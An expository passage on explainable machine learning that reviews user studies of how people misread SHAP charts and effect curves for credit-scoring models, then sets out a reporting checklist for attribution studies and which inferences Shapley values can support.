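In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tested whether readers recognise what they can't infer from a chart. They trained a neural network with six inputs on credit data and presented its output as a score for an application to raise a credit card limit.

They first interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning. The interviewees generally understood which inputs had the largest SHAP scores and whether these counted for or against the applicant. However, four of the nine also used the scores to infer what would happen if an input rose, and three used them to decide what the applicant should change. One interviewee reasoned that because three inputs had contributed negatively, "their values were low and we need to increase them". This inference would be sound if the model were linear with positive weights, but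 the chart did not show that it was.

The researchers then ran an online study with 316 participants, of whom 158 saw SHAP charts. Each participant answered ten questions about two new applicants and could always choose "cannot tell from this explanation". Four questions asked about the largest scores and their signs, which the chart displays. The correct answer to the other six was "cannot tell". Those six asked whether raising an input would raise the score, which single change would bring the score to 50, and whether an input was the most important one for all applicants.

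Some participants had only the chart and a short note explaining it. Others had first practised with a chatbot but could not use it during the test.

| Preparation | Participants | Correct on what the chart displays | Correct on what it can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart and short note | 54 | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Chatbot that explained the chart's limits | 53 | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| Chatbot that also supplied a suitable second explanation | 51 | 80.4% | 65.7% |

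(The paper gives overall accuracies of 49.3 per cent for the chart and note and 76.0 per cent for the fuller chatbot. With four questions of one kind and six of the other, the figures in the table imply 44.3 and 71.6 per cent.)

People with only the chart and note usually drew unsupported conclusions. Some may have been reluctant to choose "cannot tell", since survey questions normally have an answer, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the interviewees made the same mistakes in their own words. The gains from the chatbots are substantial, but participants had to ask at least five questions about each practice applicant and took the test straight afterwards, and few applicants would get that much preparation.

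The participants' questions are also evidence of what people want from a chart. Across all chatbot conditions, 77.5 per cent of the questions went beyond the explanation shown. In these questions, people who saw SHAP charts most often asked what the applicant could do to change the outcome.

Readers can overinterpret a display of changes too. The other 158 participants saw curves showing how the score would vary with one input while the rest stayed fixed. With only the curves and a note, they recognised just 16.4 per cent of the unanswerable questions as ones the curves couldn't answer. All nine interviewees had also used the shape or steepness of the curves to rank the inputs by importance.

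Xuan and colleagues count that ranking as an error, which is right if importance means an input's contribution to the current score. Under Främling's definition, though, the height of such a curve determines how important an input is. Part of the misunderstanding they measured therefore arises because the ordinary word "importance" has two technical meanings. A chart that labels its bars "importance" can cause the same confusion.

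The earlier study *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found the same gap between understanding what an explanation contains and noticing what it leaves unspecified. Participants found counterfactual explanations harder to understand than feature importance, but the counterfactuals were less likely to mislead them. Ease of reading is therefore a poor measure of whether a chart is safe to give to applicants.

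### Shares of responsibility

The questions in *Explanation Navigator* test whether readers treat a bar as a guarantee of how the prediction will change, but not whether they treat it as a share of responsibility for the prediction. The closest evidence on responsibility is older and comes from Lundberg and Lee, who asked people to divide credit for an output among its inputs.

In one task, 30 people considered a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only one of two symptoms, fever and cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. For a patient with both, each symptom changes the score by +5 if it is added first and −3 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1. In the other task, 52 people divided a $5 profit among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly. The profit depended only on the highest number of correct answers, and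 the Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. In both tasks, people's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

This is some evidence that the Shapley formula matches how people divide credit when asked to. It doesn't show that they would divide credit unprompted, or that they would understand a chart of the results. In the sickness score example, a reader who sees two bars of +1 might infer that curing the cough would lower the score from 2 to 1, but it would raise the score to 5. To learn how people naturally read such bars, researchers would have to show them some and ask both what the bars mean and what a cure would do.

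More detailed charts can also be hard to understand. Participants in *XALIGN* (2026) tested a tool that displays attributions alongside rules. They could see which features mattered but found it harder to understand why the model had made a particular prediction, partly because of interactions. The participants in *FINCH* (2025) were all highly experienced in machine learning, yet all of them struggled with a display of interaction effects, though three eventually felt they understood it. Joint terms may therefore correct the misleading bars for "not bad" without helping many readers.

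Another option is to draw a separate curve for each condition that changes an input's effect. Readers can then see both the input's contribution and the effect of changing it on the same plot. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes a study of such curves with 25 participants, who first received instructions on choosing the right curve and allowing for jumps caused by interactions. A refused applicant would need similar instructions.

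Legal experts disagreed about whether people need to understand SHAP plots. In interviews and questionnaires by State and colleagues, two participants thought the plots might mislead people, and another called them "uninformative". But one thought customers could use them to decide where to ask further questions, and so contest a decision without understanding the explanation.

### A reporting checklist

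Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items that a study should report with its attributions. They do not present it as an agreed standard.

| Part | What to report |
|---|---|
| The question | R1: the model and the exact output explained<br>R2: what counts as a feature, and how the display transforms the scores<br>R3: the baseline |
| The method | R4: the value function<br>R5: the path or the way of sampling sets of inputs<br>R6: which axioms hold<br>R7: the approximation error, number of samples and random seeds |
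| The evidence | R8: whether the scores change when the model's weights or training data are randomised<br>R9: a measure of faithfulness and one of stability<br>R10: known problems that apply |

R2 can change both the scores and their total. In one condition of the study in *CoAX* (2026), the display replaces negative scores with zero. Scores of 3 and −1 would become 3 and 0, so a reader who adds them would get 3 instead of 2.

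Attribution scores depend on which features are included, even when two columns contain the same information. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* considers a data set in which one column duplicates another. For an AND of two fair coin flips that both came up 1, each input has a score of 3/8. If a copy of the second coin is added as a third input, the first coin's score under the conditional rule rises to 5/12, while the second coin and its copy get 1/6 each. The total is still 3/4, so checking completeness would not reveal that the comparison between the coins has changed.

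One of the two worked examples in the checklist paper is a credit risk model. Its report states that the output is the probability of default, that there are 14 columns, and that the baseline is 1,000 training records under the marginal rule. It also states that the calculation is exact and that income has a correlation of 0.71 with the debt-to-income ratio. All this fits in one paragraph, so length is not a good reason to skip the checklist.

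Neither the checklist nor its table of failure modes covers interactions in the model. Two lenders could report the same kind of network, baseline and value function, and each publish two bars of 1/2, even though one network computes an AND and the other an OR. The faithfulness measure in R9 might show that an additive explanation fits poorly, but not which of the two functions the lender's network computes. A study could fill this gap by reporting the size of the joint terms or the leave-one-out scores.

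### Inferences that the stated choices permit

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) argues that explanations are statistics of complicated functions, and that researchers must say how each statistic relates to the questions people ask. This description fits Shapley values well because they are averages, and an average can hide very different contributions, as it does for AND and OR.

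The table shows what a reader can infer from exact, complete Shapley values if the report states the baseline, value function and output scale.

| Inference | When the scores support it |
|---|---|
| These bars cover a certain part of the gap between the prediction and the baseline | Always, in the units of the stated scale |
| Returning this input to its baseline would remove the amount in its bar | The model is additive on that scale, and the value function uses a single reference or the marginal rule |
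| Raising this input would raise the output | The model is linear, the value function is one of those two, and the reader knows whether the input is above or below its baseline average |
| The model uses this input | The score is not zero, and the value function is one of those two |
| The model ignores this input | Never from a zero score alone |
| This input guaranteed the outcome, or was necessary for it | Never from the scores alone |

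The baseline determines which difference the bars explain. In the credit-risk example, the baseline is a sample of all the training records, so a reader can say how an applicant's predicted risk differs from the average risk in those records. The bars don't explain what separated the applicant from people who were approved, and a reader can't compare them with bars from a chart whose baseline is approved applicants.

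The value function determines whether a non-zero score is evidence about the model alone or about both the model and the data. In the removals firm's case, a reader who knows that the report uses the conditional rule can infer from the score for lifting ability that this feature is informative about the prediction, but not that the firm's model uses it.

The meaning of an attribution score depends on the output scale. A score of 1.7 in log-odds can correspond to a large change in probability or almost none, because probabilities are compressed near 0 and 1, so a reader also needs to know the starting point.
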